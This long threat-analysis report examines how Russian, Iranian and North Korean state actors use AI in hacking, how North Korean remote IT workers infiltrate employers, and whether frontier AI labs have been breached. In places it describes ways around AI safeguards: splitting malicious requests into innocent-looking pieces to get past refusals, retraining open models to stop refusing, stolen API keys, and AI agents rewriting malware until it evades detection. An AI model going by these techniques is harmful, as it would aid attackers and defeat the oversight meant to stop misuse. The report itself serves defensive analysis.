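The files could still have been useful to the worker's superiors, because some of the organisations that run IT workers also buy parts for weapons. According to the MSMT's report, staff at Ryugyong Technology Company, which belongs to North Korea's Munitions Industry Department, had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and tried to buy drone components, while the company's IT workers held jobs at more than eight companies abroad. Even China arrested a North Korean IT worker in March 2025, for allegedly stealing information about Chinese military technology.

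#### AI companies as employers

Mandiant lists AI among the sectors where the workers sought jobs in Europe in 2024, along with blockchain, web development, defence and government. On freelancing sites, workers advertise AI skills because clients want them, and one of their projects in Britain was an AI web application. They seem to be looking for well-paid work, since an AI engineer's salary would easily cover the $10,000 monthly quota.

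A worker who takes a job for the money can still steal something valuable from the employer. At a frontier AI developer, research jobs would probably be the hardest for North Koreans to get, because researchers tend to work closely with colleagues who know them. Contract work maintaining a website or an internal tool would be easier to get. The FBI (2025) describes contract IT work as a common way for North Koreans to get hired. A developer should therefore require its staffing agencies to run the same checks it runs on its own employees, and should give contractors access only to the research code they need.

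### Which checks would stop them?

The FBI says no single sign reliably identifies these workers. It recommends several layers of checks throughout a person's employment, which it calls "identity in depth", but each layer has a gap.

#### Meeting the applicant in person

The July 2026 alert advises job platforms to consider requiring in-person interviews. An applicant couldn't use an AI-generated face in person, and a worker in Dandong couldn't easily attend. But workers increasingly send other people to meet employers, and they have paid Americans to take drug tests and submit fingerprints. A helper who uses their own name will have genuine papers and matching fingerprints.

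The meeting shows that a real person exists, but not that this person will do the work. An employer can learn more by testing the applicant's programming skills at the meeting. A helper who can't program would fail, and one who can would probably charge more. After hiring, the manager could occasionally call the employee at short notice and ask them to explain some recent code. The manager should also check that the person on the call is the one who came to the interview.

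References from other employees can be unreliable too. According to an indictment in Georgia, a North Korean working at a Serbian company recommended a supposed acquaintance, who was also North Korean, and the company hired the acquaintance. Any safeguard that requires a second person's approval has the same weakness, because both people could belong to the same team.

#### Controlling where laptops are used

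Checking a laptop's location doesn't help much, because a machine in a laptop farm really is where the employee claims to live. Making new staff collect their laptops in person is somewhat better, but a helper can collect one and take it home.

A company can block remote-desktop software that it hasn't approved. KVM switches are harder to detect. The laptop can usually identify the equipment plugged into it, so a security team could look for parts associated with these switches. But Otto reports that since May 2026 CrowdStrike has seen the workers change their equipment's identifiers, so that a device for capturing the laptop's screen appeared to be a webcam. They used the same disguised device in several jobs, which a security company with many customers could notice but a single employer couldn't.

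Security keys that need a physical touch would make a laptop farm more work to run, though a patient accomplice could still manage it. If an accomplice looks after 24 laptops and each one requires a touch four times a day, somebody has to be at home to press a key 96 times a day.

A simpler option for an AI developer is to allow its most sensitive work only in the office. A laptop farm can't help a person in China who has to come to an office in San Francisco every day. However, the company loses good people who can't or won't move.

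#### Limiting what new staff can reach

New employees rarely need access to everything, and tight limits would reduce what an impostor could steal. But limits that expire after a probation period may only delay the theft. In the Georgia case, the two men accused of stealing cryptocurrency from their employers had been in their jobs for about nine and fifteen months and had earned enough trust to handle the money.

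A company is safer if it bases each employee's access on what the job requires, however long the person has held it. It should also look for unusual copying, such as an employee downloading every repository they can open. Both measures would help against dishonest employees of any nationality.

When a company dismisses a suspected worker, it should close all of that person's accounts before telling them. It should also cancel any passwords and tokens they could have copied.

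### The burden on honest applicants

Many of the warning signs also apply to ordinary remote workers. Honest people use VPNs, work at odd hours, move house and have bad webcams. Someone who changed their name when they married may have a diploma and a bank account in different names. According to Otto, the FBI warned that crude filters would screen out qualified applicants.

When fewer applicants are North Korean workers, honest people make up a larger share of those a filter flags. If 20 of 1,000 applicants are North Korean workers, and a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants, it flags 18 North Korean workers and 49 honest people, so nearly three-quarters of those it flags are honest.

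A second check on the flagged applicants can clear most of the honest ones. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 16 North Koreans and only two or three honest people remain flagged, but four North Koreans get through instead of two. In practice the mistakes are often related, because a person who travels a lot may trigger several warnings at once. A human should therefore review the remaining cases and let the applicants explain.

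#### Applicants of Asian origin

Employers could break US law, which prohibits hiring discrimination by race or national origin, if they asked only applicants with Korean or Chinese names or faces for extra documents. AI developers that looked more closely at these applicants would also lose talent, because many leading researchers in their field were born in Asia.

Judging applicants by their ethnicity would also miss many of the North Korean workers and treat honest Korean Americans as suspects. The workers have claimed to be Italian, Ukrainian, Serbian, Mexican, Egyptian and American, among other nationalities. The person on camera may be an American with no Korean ancestry, or a freelancer from Pakistan or Nigeria.

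The fairest approach is to run the same checks, at the same stage, on everyone who applies for the same kind of job. An employer that requires an in-person meeting should pay for the journey and offer an alternative to people who can't travel because of a disability or caring duties. Holding the meeting only after a job offer would spare most applicants the trip. Other checks, such as watching for mass copying of code, put almost no burden on honest staff.

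### Have arrests and sanctions reduced the scheme?

US authorities have repeatedly acted against the scheme. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025) is the source for the November 2025 action in the table, and *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) is the source for the last entry.

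| Date | What US authorities did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers | Justice Department |
| November 2025 | Announced guilty pleas and moves to confiscate more than $15 million | Crowell & Moring |
| March 2026 | Sanctioned six people and two companies | Treasury Department |
| May 2026 | Sentenced two Americans to 18 months in prison each for schemes that reached nearly 70 companies | Fortune |
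| October 2026 | Charged 14 people and announced searches of more than 40 homes in Texas | Otto |
| October 2026 | Sanctioned Russians and North Koreans accused of laundering the workers' wages | Greig |

There is no good evidence that these actions have made the scheme smaller overall. The MSMT's estimate of a modest fall in revenue covers 2024, which was before any of the actions in the table. CrowdStrike's count of incidents roughly tripled in the year to mid-2025, though better detection may explain some of the increase. No comparable revenue estimate is available for 2025 or 2026.

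Agents seized about 187 computers and other devices in Texas, a small number compared with the whole scheme. If each had brought in the full $10,000 monthly quota for a worker, losing them would cost North Korea about $22 million a year, or 3% to 6% of its estimated IT-worker revenue in 2024. The real loss is probably smaller, because some workers hold several jobs and they can apply for new ones. CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, expects such raids to have a limited, mostly local effect.

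In response to the arrests and the US crackdown, the workers looked for more jobs in Europe, and they now pay helpers to do more of the tasks that might expose them. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Otto that each seized laptop and exposed helper makes the scheme more expensive. Prison sentences may also discourage people who see hosting laptops as easy money.

Sanctions have a weaker record. The US sanctioned Alis, a North Korean IT company, in 2024. In October 2026 the Treasury described one of Alis's senior employees as the leader of a team of IT workers in Russia, so the sanctions evidently hadn't closed the business. Most of the workers are in countries that won't arrest them for the US. China has sent groups of North Korean workers home, but MSMT reports no sign that China acted on information it received in 2024 about four IT teams. Russia planned to take in 350 to 1,800 more IT workers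 in 2025.

North Korea is also basing more of these workers at home, where foreign police can't reach them. But workers there depend more on people abroad to get them jobs and move their money, so arresting those helpers could do more damage than it has so far.

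## How much does AI add to what these hackers can do?

North Korea's remote workers use AI to write job applications and change their faces on camera. State hackers from all three countries use it for tasks from researching targets to rebuilding malware that security software has caught. AI saves them a lot of labour, which helps most in programs with many operators but few experts. There is much less public evidence that it lets Iran or North Korea carry out operations that only the most capable agencies could manage before.

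In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed accounts belonging to Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Chinese state hackers. The hackers had mostly used its models to look things up, translate, draft phishing emails and fix code, and OpenAI thought the models gave them only a small advantage. In October 2025 OpenAI still thought hackers were using AI to speed up old methods. In cases that companies reported in 2026, some hackers handed much more of the work to AI.

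### Research on targets

Before an attack, hackers need to know who works for the target and what each person can access. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had asked AI models to map large companies' suppliers and departments, especially finance, internal security and human resources. One attacker tried to identify the exact computer that an important person used, and asked for photographs of that person using it. Google doesn't connect these requests to particular countries.

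Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers linked to Iran who used Claude to build an automated profiling system and ran it on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Another user linked to Iran collected public information on US warships in the region, including personnel names from photo captions, and listed known flaws in equipment that ships carry. An Iranian surveillance unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

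Analysts could have done most of this by hand, but it would have taken far longer. AI researchers would be easy to profile in the same way. Their papers list their co-authors, and their talks and public code show what they work on, so a model could quickly suggest which employees train a company's models and which run its computers.

### Deception

The Iranian group APT42 uses Google's Gemini and other models to gather public information and write phishing messages, according to the Israeli news site ynet's summary of Google's September 2026 findings. APT42 sometimes corresponds with a target for weeks before sending a link, which limits how many targets each operator can handle. A model could keep up many such conversations at once, in fluent English or Hebrew. It would also make fewer mistakes like the misspelled name that gave away one of the group's emails to Israeli academics.

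Iranian propagandists use models to write detailed instructions for image generators, including the studio lighting and skin texture, so that their invented people look real. North Korean hackers also seem to use AI to make bait. Genians, a South Korean security company, found fake investment reports that the group Kimsuky had apparently generated with AI, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026).

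People are more likely to click the link in a better-written phishing email, but a passkey still won't work on the fake login page.

### Writing and disguising malware

Google found two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organisations by hackers with suspected links to Russia. Both contain a lot of AI-written filler code, which does nothing except make the program look harmless. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, the model added comments explaining that certain blocks of code weren't used, and the hackers left those comments in. AI made this disguise quick to produce, but it didn't fool Google's analysts.

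An Iranian hacker used free Claude accounts to write spying tools aimed at people inside Iran, including one that recorded what they typed in the messaging app Telegram. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the hacker split a project into small pieces that looked innocent. The hacker also designed tools for stealing Microsoft 365 mailboxes. Anthropic saw the hacker build and test tools but saw no live attacks.

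The most advanced of Anthropic's state cases involves a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group behind the 2026 hotel Wi-Fi attacks. The operator's AI agents monitored whether any security product detected the malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until none did.

Normally, when a security company learns to recognise a tool, the hackers have to spend time on a new one. Rebuilding the tool automatically takes much less time. Anthropic says that capable hackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't say how often the rebuilt malware escaped notice on victims' computers. Defenders can also look for what malware does, such as copying login tokens, because that is harder to change than the code.

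Using AI to rewrite malware could also remove clues about who wrote it. Google linked the Axios attack to North Korea mainly through similarities to an older backdoor, and a model could erase many such similarities. Anthropic already considers an attack's sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind it.

### Finding flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group also called Andariel, send an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known software flaws. APT45 also used the model to check exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Most known flaws have fixes, but many companies install them late. Google thinks APT45 is building a collection of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI, but it doesn't name anyone attacked with them.

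Zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, are more valuable to hackers because no fix exists. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes hackers developed with AI. The hackers were criminals with no reported connection to a state. Their exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented a mass attack.

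A small Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude examine the software of network devices around the clock. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though some may turn out to be useless. North Korean hackers have already used zero-days, so AI would probably give them more of these rather than a new kind of ability.

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The count doesn't show how many of them AI helped to find, and some of the increase may come from investigators getting better at noticing them.

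Much of the exploit code AI produces doesn't work. On 21 October developers released fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and although most were probably AI-generated and broken, an attacker needs only one that works.

### Running an intrusion

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Chinese state hackers used Claude Code to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the hackers chose the targets and directed the final copying of stolen data.

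In November 2026 Google described what it believes is the first attack that AI carried out entirely on its own. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, studies newly released fixes to widely used software, works out which flaws they repair, then writes and runs exploits for those flaws. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

The system's code contained comments in Russian, but Google named no group or government. Many people outside Russia speak Russian, programmers copy one another's code, and the GRU's forgery at the 2018 Olympics shows that hackers can plant false clues. The hackers also had a tool that deleted rival attackers' backdoors, which fits criminals competing for the same websites at least as well as spies. Otto reports that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, which would make them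 a poor choice for an agency that wants to stay hidden for months. The case is therefore weak evidence about the Russian state's abilities, though a government could build something similar.

The operator linked to Midnight Blizzard had people choose its targets, and Anthropic identified more than 20 of them. AI ran commands on victims' systems under human direction, and scheduled jobs renewed stolen tokens automatically. AI also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The hackers took the software development kit for a drone's vision system from one victim, and within several days they had worked out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product.

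Fast sorting of stolen data could be especially damaging to an AI developer. A spy who stole a research team's email might need weeks to find the few messages that describe an important training method, whereas a model could search all the email in hours.

AI also leaves defenders less time to react. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used Claude to get from a developer's stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

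The public evidence mostly shows Iranian and North Korean hackers using AI to prepare attacks, and the same is true of hackers in general. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and found that 560 (67%) had used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between systems inside a victim's network.

### Kimsuky's models on its own machines

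Every case Anthropic described came to light because the hackers sent their requests to Claude. In August 2026, Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up software for running AI models on machines it controlled, along with a document search system, speech-to-text software and frameworks for building AI agents. AsiaOne, which covered the findings, noted that they could not be independently verified.

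When hackers run a model themselves, no AI company can see their prompts or ban their account. Kimsuky, for example, could search stolen diplomatic papers this way without showing them to an American company. Hackers can also retrain an openly available model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

This independence has drawbacks. The best openly available models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones, and running a large one takes expensive chips. Kimsuky also had Cursor, a code editor that normally sends requests to outside AI services, so the group may still have been using commercial models. Genians found the tools but didn't show how much the hackers had accomplished with them.

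Hackers who don't have enough chips to run AI models can use a victim's computers instead. ynet reports that a Chinese espionage group installed open models in the cloud systems of organisations it had broken into, so the victims paid for the computing and no AI company monitored the requests. Other hackers use stolen API keys, which make their requests look like a paying customer's. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using AI accessed entirely through stolen keys.

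Banning an account also doesn't undo the work its owner has already done. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the account didn't affect it. AI companies could therefore report less state hacking in future even if hackers were using AI more.

### What the misuse reports leave out

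Each company sees only what happens on its own services. If a hacker researches a target with Gemini, writes malware with Claude and runs the attack with a local model, Google and Anthropic each see only one step. The number of cases from each country also depends on which hackers the companies recognise, so a careful Russian group may never appear, while an Iranian group that reuses an old account may appear several times.

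The published cases aren't typical either. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, and the 832 accounts include only those for which it had enough detail to classify the techniques. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. The rating measures how much AI could have helped as well as what happened.

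Showing that AI changed an attack's outcome is even harder. The SVR broke into SolarWinds' customers and Microsoft without any known help from AI, so it might have stolen the drone designs without AI too. To measure the difference, researchers would need to compare similar hackers working with and without a model, but nobody has published such a comparison for a state group. The best available evidence is the speed and number of attacks that very small teams now carry out.

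### Does AI move the weaker programs up the scale?

Google warned in September 2026 that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). That is most plausible at the bottom of RAND's scale, where OC2 is one capable person and OC3 is ten professionals. The activist with stolen API keys was one person but probably did OC3 work, getting inside at least 14 of 42 targets and building a search engine for the stolen data.

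North Korea could benefit a lot from this change. It has large numbers of workers with modest skills, including the operators who seemed afraid to edit a colleague's malicious code. A model could help many of them do work that used to need a specialist. Iran's hackers could benefit too, because they work largely by hand.

Moving from OC3 to OC4 is harder because an OC4 operation has a hundred people from several professions working for a year, and AI can do only some of their work.

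| What a stronger operation needs | How AI helps | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | It writes code, researches targets and sorts stolen files | People who can get hired, bribe an employee or enter a building |
| Rare expertise | It explains unfamiliar systems and finds some flaws | Knowledge of a developer's private systems |
| Time | It shortens some tasks from weeks to hours | The discipline to stay hidden for months |
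| State support | Very little | Intercepted communications, informants and legal protection |

Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers already have state support, and AI could make up for some of what they lack. An Iranian team with good AI models and an informant inside a cloud company might manage an OC4 operation that it couldn't have staffed before. There is no public example of this, and nothing suggests that AI has given any of the three countries the expertise that an OC5 operation requires.

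AI may do more to increase the number of attacks than to improve the best ones. Suppose each attempt to get into an AI developer through an employee or supplier independently has a 1% chance of success. Ten attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, while 200 would have about an 87% chance. A program that can make 200 attempts is therefore much more dangerous than one that can make 10, even if its attempts are no more sophisticated.

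RAND's estimates of which defences stop which attackers date from 2024, so a company that planned for OC3 attackers that year should check whether its defences are still sufficient. It should especially check how quickly it can respond, because an intrusion that once took weeks may now take hours.

### Defenders have the same models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. The program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to help them find and fix flaws in their own software. Guru and colleagues rated the model's ability to find and exploit flaws as close to that of the most skilled human researchers, though that is Anthropic's judgement of its own model.

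The restricted release of Mythos gave defenders a head start, which will shrink as other models catch up. It also seems to have kept the model away from known hackers for a while, since Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or the related Fable models in the cases it investigated up to August 2026, though some misuse may have gone undetected.

Google also uses its own models for defence. Its AI agent Big Sleep searches for unknown software flaws and helped find one that attackers were about to use. Another agent, CodeMender, writes fixes. Defenders have some advantages here because a software company can examine its own source code before release, and one repair can protect every customer.

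But a fix protects customers only after they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was, which exploit_agent relies on. If AI helps defenders find many more flaws, attackers will have many more fixes to study, and companies that update slowly could be worse off. Waiting to install new releases would also become riskier, even though that precaution would have kept the poisoned Axios package out of OpenAI.

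Finding software flaws also doesn't stop attacks that don't exploit them. The SVR guessed a password at Microsoft, and Stryker's attackers used an administrator's account. AI can help a security team notice unusual logins, but simpler protections against such attacks, such as blocking device-code login and requiring a second person to approve a mass wipe, work whether a person or an AI model carries out the attack.

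## Has any of the three attacked a leading AI developer directly?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that Russia, Iran or North Korea has stolen model weights or algorithmic secrets from a frontier AI developer, or tried to. North Korean malware ran inside OpenAI through the poisoned Axios package, but nothing suggests that the hackers targeted OpenAI specifically. Hackers from all three countries also use AI companies' products, which requires only an ordinary account.

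### What Google has seen

In February 2026, Google reported in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* that it had not observed state hacking groups directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products. Google trains frontier models and tracks state hackers, so it is well placed to notice such attacks.

The full findings from Google Threat Intelligence Group limit this statement to 2025 and to groups that Google already tracks. They don't rule out an attack by an unidentified group, or one that Google couldn't see at another company. Google also doesn't define "direct attack," so if a hacker used an engineer's stolen token to copy a model's weights, Google might call that an attack on the company's network rather than on the model.

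In 2025 Google did see distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Companies and researchers did this through ordinary access to Gemini, so they didn't have to break in. In one case they sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. By September 2026 some campaigns against Google's models involved more than 100 million prompts, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026).

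Public accusations of distillation mostly concern China. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar complaint about Chinese competitors the same week. A Russian or Iranian company could be doing the same thing unnoticed, since the people behind these campaigns hide their locations with proxies, stolen credentials and fake accounts.

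#### What changed in September

Google's later findings indicate that the February statement no longer describes the overall threat. State-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June 2026, according to Coker's summary of Google's September report. The targeting went "beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies" to governments, armed forces and healthcare, which implies that some AI labs were also targets.

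But the only state group that Coker names in connection with this theft is Chinese, and it targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. The extortion gangs took models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One victim made AI tools for generating media. Mitchell, covering the same report, describes Russian and Iranian groups only as users of AI. One Russian group, for example, tried using models in bots that monitor Telegram channels.

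### Sorting the known events

| Class | Event | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack on a frontier AI developer | None publicly known | |
| Broad campaign that reached an AI developer | A poisoned Axios package ran in an OpenAI signing job, 2026 | North Korea |
| Broad campaign that reached an AI developer | A remote-worker network took files from an AI defence contractor, 2024 | North Korea |
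| Attack on a supplier or cloud host | The SVR read executives' email at Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia |
| Attack on a supplier or cloud host | GRU-linked hackers broke into devices that customers ran in Amazon's cloud, 2021–25 | Russia |
| Attack on a supplier or cloud host | Drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, 2026 | Iran |
| Misuse of an AI company's product | Hackers matching the SVR's Midnight Blizzard used Claude in an espionage campaign, 2026 | Russia |
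| Misuse of an AI company's product | APT42 used Gemini to research targets and invent personas, 2025 | Iran |
| Misuse of an AI company's product | Hackers put a backdoor in Claude Code settings at cryptocurrency firms, 2026 | North Korea |

The clearest public case of one of these programs taking files from a company that builds AI involves the defence contractor, which isn't a frontier developer.

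The SVR's break-in at Microsoft is the hardest to classify. It fits better as an attack on a cloud host than on an AI developer, because the hackers were first looking for what Microsoft knew about them, and Microsoft initially found no evidence that they had reached its AI systems. But Microsoft also trains its own models and has hosted OpenAI's, so one could reasonably call the break-in a deliberate attack on an AI developer.

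In the product misuse cases, the hackers showed little interest in AI companies as victims. The Russia-linked hackers who used Claude targeted government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a North Korean group used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies. The same kind of research would help a fake recruiter approach engineers at an AI developer, but Google doesn't report that the group did this.

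#### Cases that come close

In November 2023 a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for flooding ChatGPT with traffic, a kind of attack that made the service unreliable but can't be used to steal anything. Some researchers had suspected the group was a Russian front, but US prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running it and didn't accuse Russia of directing them.

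In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving some of the material to Iran. The case concerned processors for mobile devices rather than AI models, and prosecutors did not charge the engineers with spying for Iran's government.

The clearest public example of state-linked hackers targeting a frontier developer's staff again involves China. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed a failed attempt by suspected Chinese hackers, who had posed as a ChatGPT user needing help and emailed malware to its employees. Since AI companies sometimes report even failed attacks like this one, the lack of a similar report about Russia, Iran or North Korea is some evidence that they have not made such an attempt.

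### How long an intrusion can stay hidden

The SVR's hackers went unnoticed for almost two years at SolarWinds and about seven weeks at Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *‘Most Prevalent’ Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025) reports Google's finding that one group of suspected Chinese hackers stayed in its victims' networks for more than a year on average. These figures include only intrusions that someone eventually found, so the true average may be longer.

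A spy who got into an AI developer in the summer of 2026 could therefore easily still be there. The public record is more informative about 2023 and 2024, because investigators have had more time to find intrusions from those years and journalists more time to hear about them.

The developers' defences probably do not explain the empty record, at least for the most capable state attackers. On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, but not a skilled state team.

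Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and says no frontier developer meets that bar. RAND's levels measure how well a company can prevent theft, not how quickly it would detect a theft, but a company that can't keep a state's hackers out may also have trouble detecting them.

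### What AI companies have to disclose

A developer that finds an intruder may not have to tell the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from an employee forum. OpenAI told its staff and board but made no public announcement, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker, but outsiders have no way to check.

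Since December 2023, the United States has required publicly traded companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The government can allow a delay for national security reasons. The rule applies to Alphabet, Google's parent company, but it didn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic in 2024 or 2025, when both were private. A public company can also decide that the theft of some research code isn't material.

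California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy could copy a model without the developer having to report it. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

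The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. European officials might therefore learn of a theft quickly, but the code doesn't require the company to tell the public.

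Data protection laws in California and the EU can require a company to notify people whose personal information hackers have taken. A model's weights and training code usually aren't personal information, so these laws are much more likely to make a company disclose the theft of customer conversations than the theft of a training method.

Companies sometimes have practical reasons to disclose an attack. OpenAI had to explain the Axios incident because Mac users needed to update their apps. Users would not need to do anything if model weights were stolen, and announcing the theft could embarrass the company and show the thieves what investigators knew.

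### How much does the silence count?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability after learning something new, gives a way to answer this. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that at least one of the three countries has broken into a frontier developer to look for weights or secrets. Let s be the chance that a real break-in would have stayed secret until now. If nobody publishes false reports, then:

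P(break-in, given no reports) = (p × s) / (p × s + 1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 50% and s is 60%. Out of 100 imaginary histories, 50 contain a break-in, and 30 of those break-ins stay secret. The other 50 contain no break-in, so they produce no reports. That makes 80 histories without reports, 30 of which contain a break-in. The absence of reports therefore lowers the probability of a break-in only modestly, from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%.

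The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Probability before considering the silence | If 20% of break-ins stay secret | If 60% stay secret | If 90% stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| 25% | 6% | 17% | 23% |
| 50% | 17% | 38% | 47% |
| 75% | 38% | 64% | 73% |

A 60% chance that a state's break-in stays secret is plausible. For the public to learn of one, the company has to notice it, investigators have to work out who was responsible, and somebody has to publish the finding. If the chances of these steps are 70%, 80% and 70%, the public learns of about 39% of break-ins. The company would be much less likely to have already noticed a break-in that began a few months ago.

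The starting probability is harder to choose. A good basis is how often these countries break into similar companies. If the starting probability also reflected the lack of reports, the calculation would count that evidence twice.

North Korean intrusions at technology companies seem to be frequent. The country's remote workers accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector, meaning those in which a person operates inside the network, according to BriefGlance's *The AI Arms Race Goes Covert*, which summarises a CrowdStrike report. CrowdStrike also attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted" intrusions to China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). The two shares total more than 100%, so they must come from different counts, and neither measures the risk to a particular company. A North Korean worker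 who takes a job for the wages may also never look for AI secrets.

The probability also depends on what counts as an attack. If every phishing email that a filter blocked counted, the starting probability would be close to 100%, and the silence would hardly change it.

The chance that an attack stays secret also depends on what the hackers want. Iran's Handala persona boasts about its attacks, and a company can't easily hide that all its laptops have been wiped. If only 10% of such attacks would stay secret, the lack of reports lowers a prior estimate of 50% that one has happened to about 9%. Russia's SVR wants nobody to notice its intrusions, and reading a research team's email doesn't disrupt anything. If 90% of those intrusions would stay secret, the same 50% estimate falls only to 47%. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that Iran hasn't wiped a frontier developer's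 systems, but very weak evidence that Russian spies haven't read its email.

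## What would each government gain from stealing or damaging an AI model?

None of the three governments has said publicly that it wants a Western AI model. Outsiders have to infer each government's motives from what the country lacks, what its leaders ask for and what its hackers already steal.

### Russia

Russia has its own AI models. The internet company Yandex makes YandexGPT, and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, makes GigaChat. Anton Frolov, who runs Sberbank's generative AI work, told the state news service Vesti (2026) that Russian models are about six months behind China's and perhaps 12 months behind the best American ones. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, gives the same estimate for China but fears the gap will last, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. Both men have a reason to understate the gap because Sberbank sells its models. Yandex's director of AI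 development expects the gap to grow, BFM (2026) reports.

All three blame a shortage of computing power. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Russia makes no advanced chips, that sanctions have halted its imports of American ones, and that its AI supercomputers predate the invasion of Ukraine. Russian factories can mass-produce only chips of 90 to 180 nanometres, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Leading manufacturers were making such chips around 2000. Gref went to China in May 2026 to ask for its best chips, but a person who knew about the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive.

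Stolen weights would let Russia catch up with one American model immediately, but without more chips it would start to fall behind again as soon as the developer released its next model. Gref says the winners in AI are now those who can run many experiments at the same time, and that takes chips. Algorithmic secrets might be worth more to Russia, because better training methods would let it get more out of the few chips it has.

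Russia couldn't easily use a stolen model in public. A new law puts domestic models under state control, and the government wants to sell this approach abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). Russia's digital minister expects to register at least two "sovereign" models in spring 2027 and give them priority in government and critical infrastructure, Profile (2026) reports. If one of them were an obvious copy of an American model, it would embarrass the government and the developers. Russian engineers could instead secretly use a stolen model to help train a domestic one, though there is no public evidence that they have tried.

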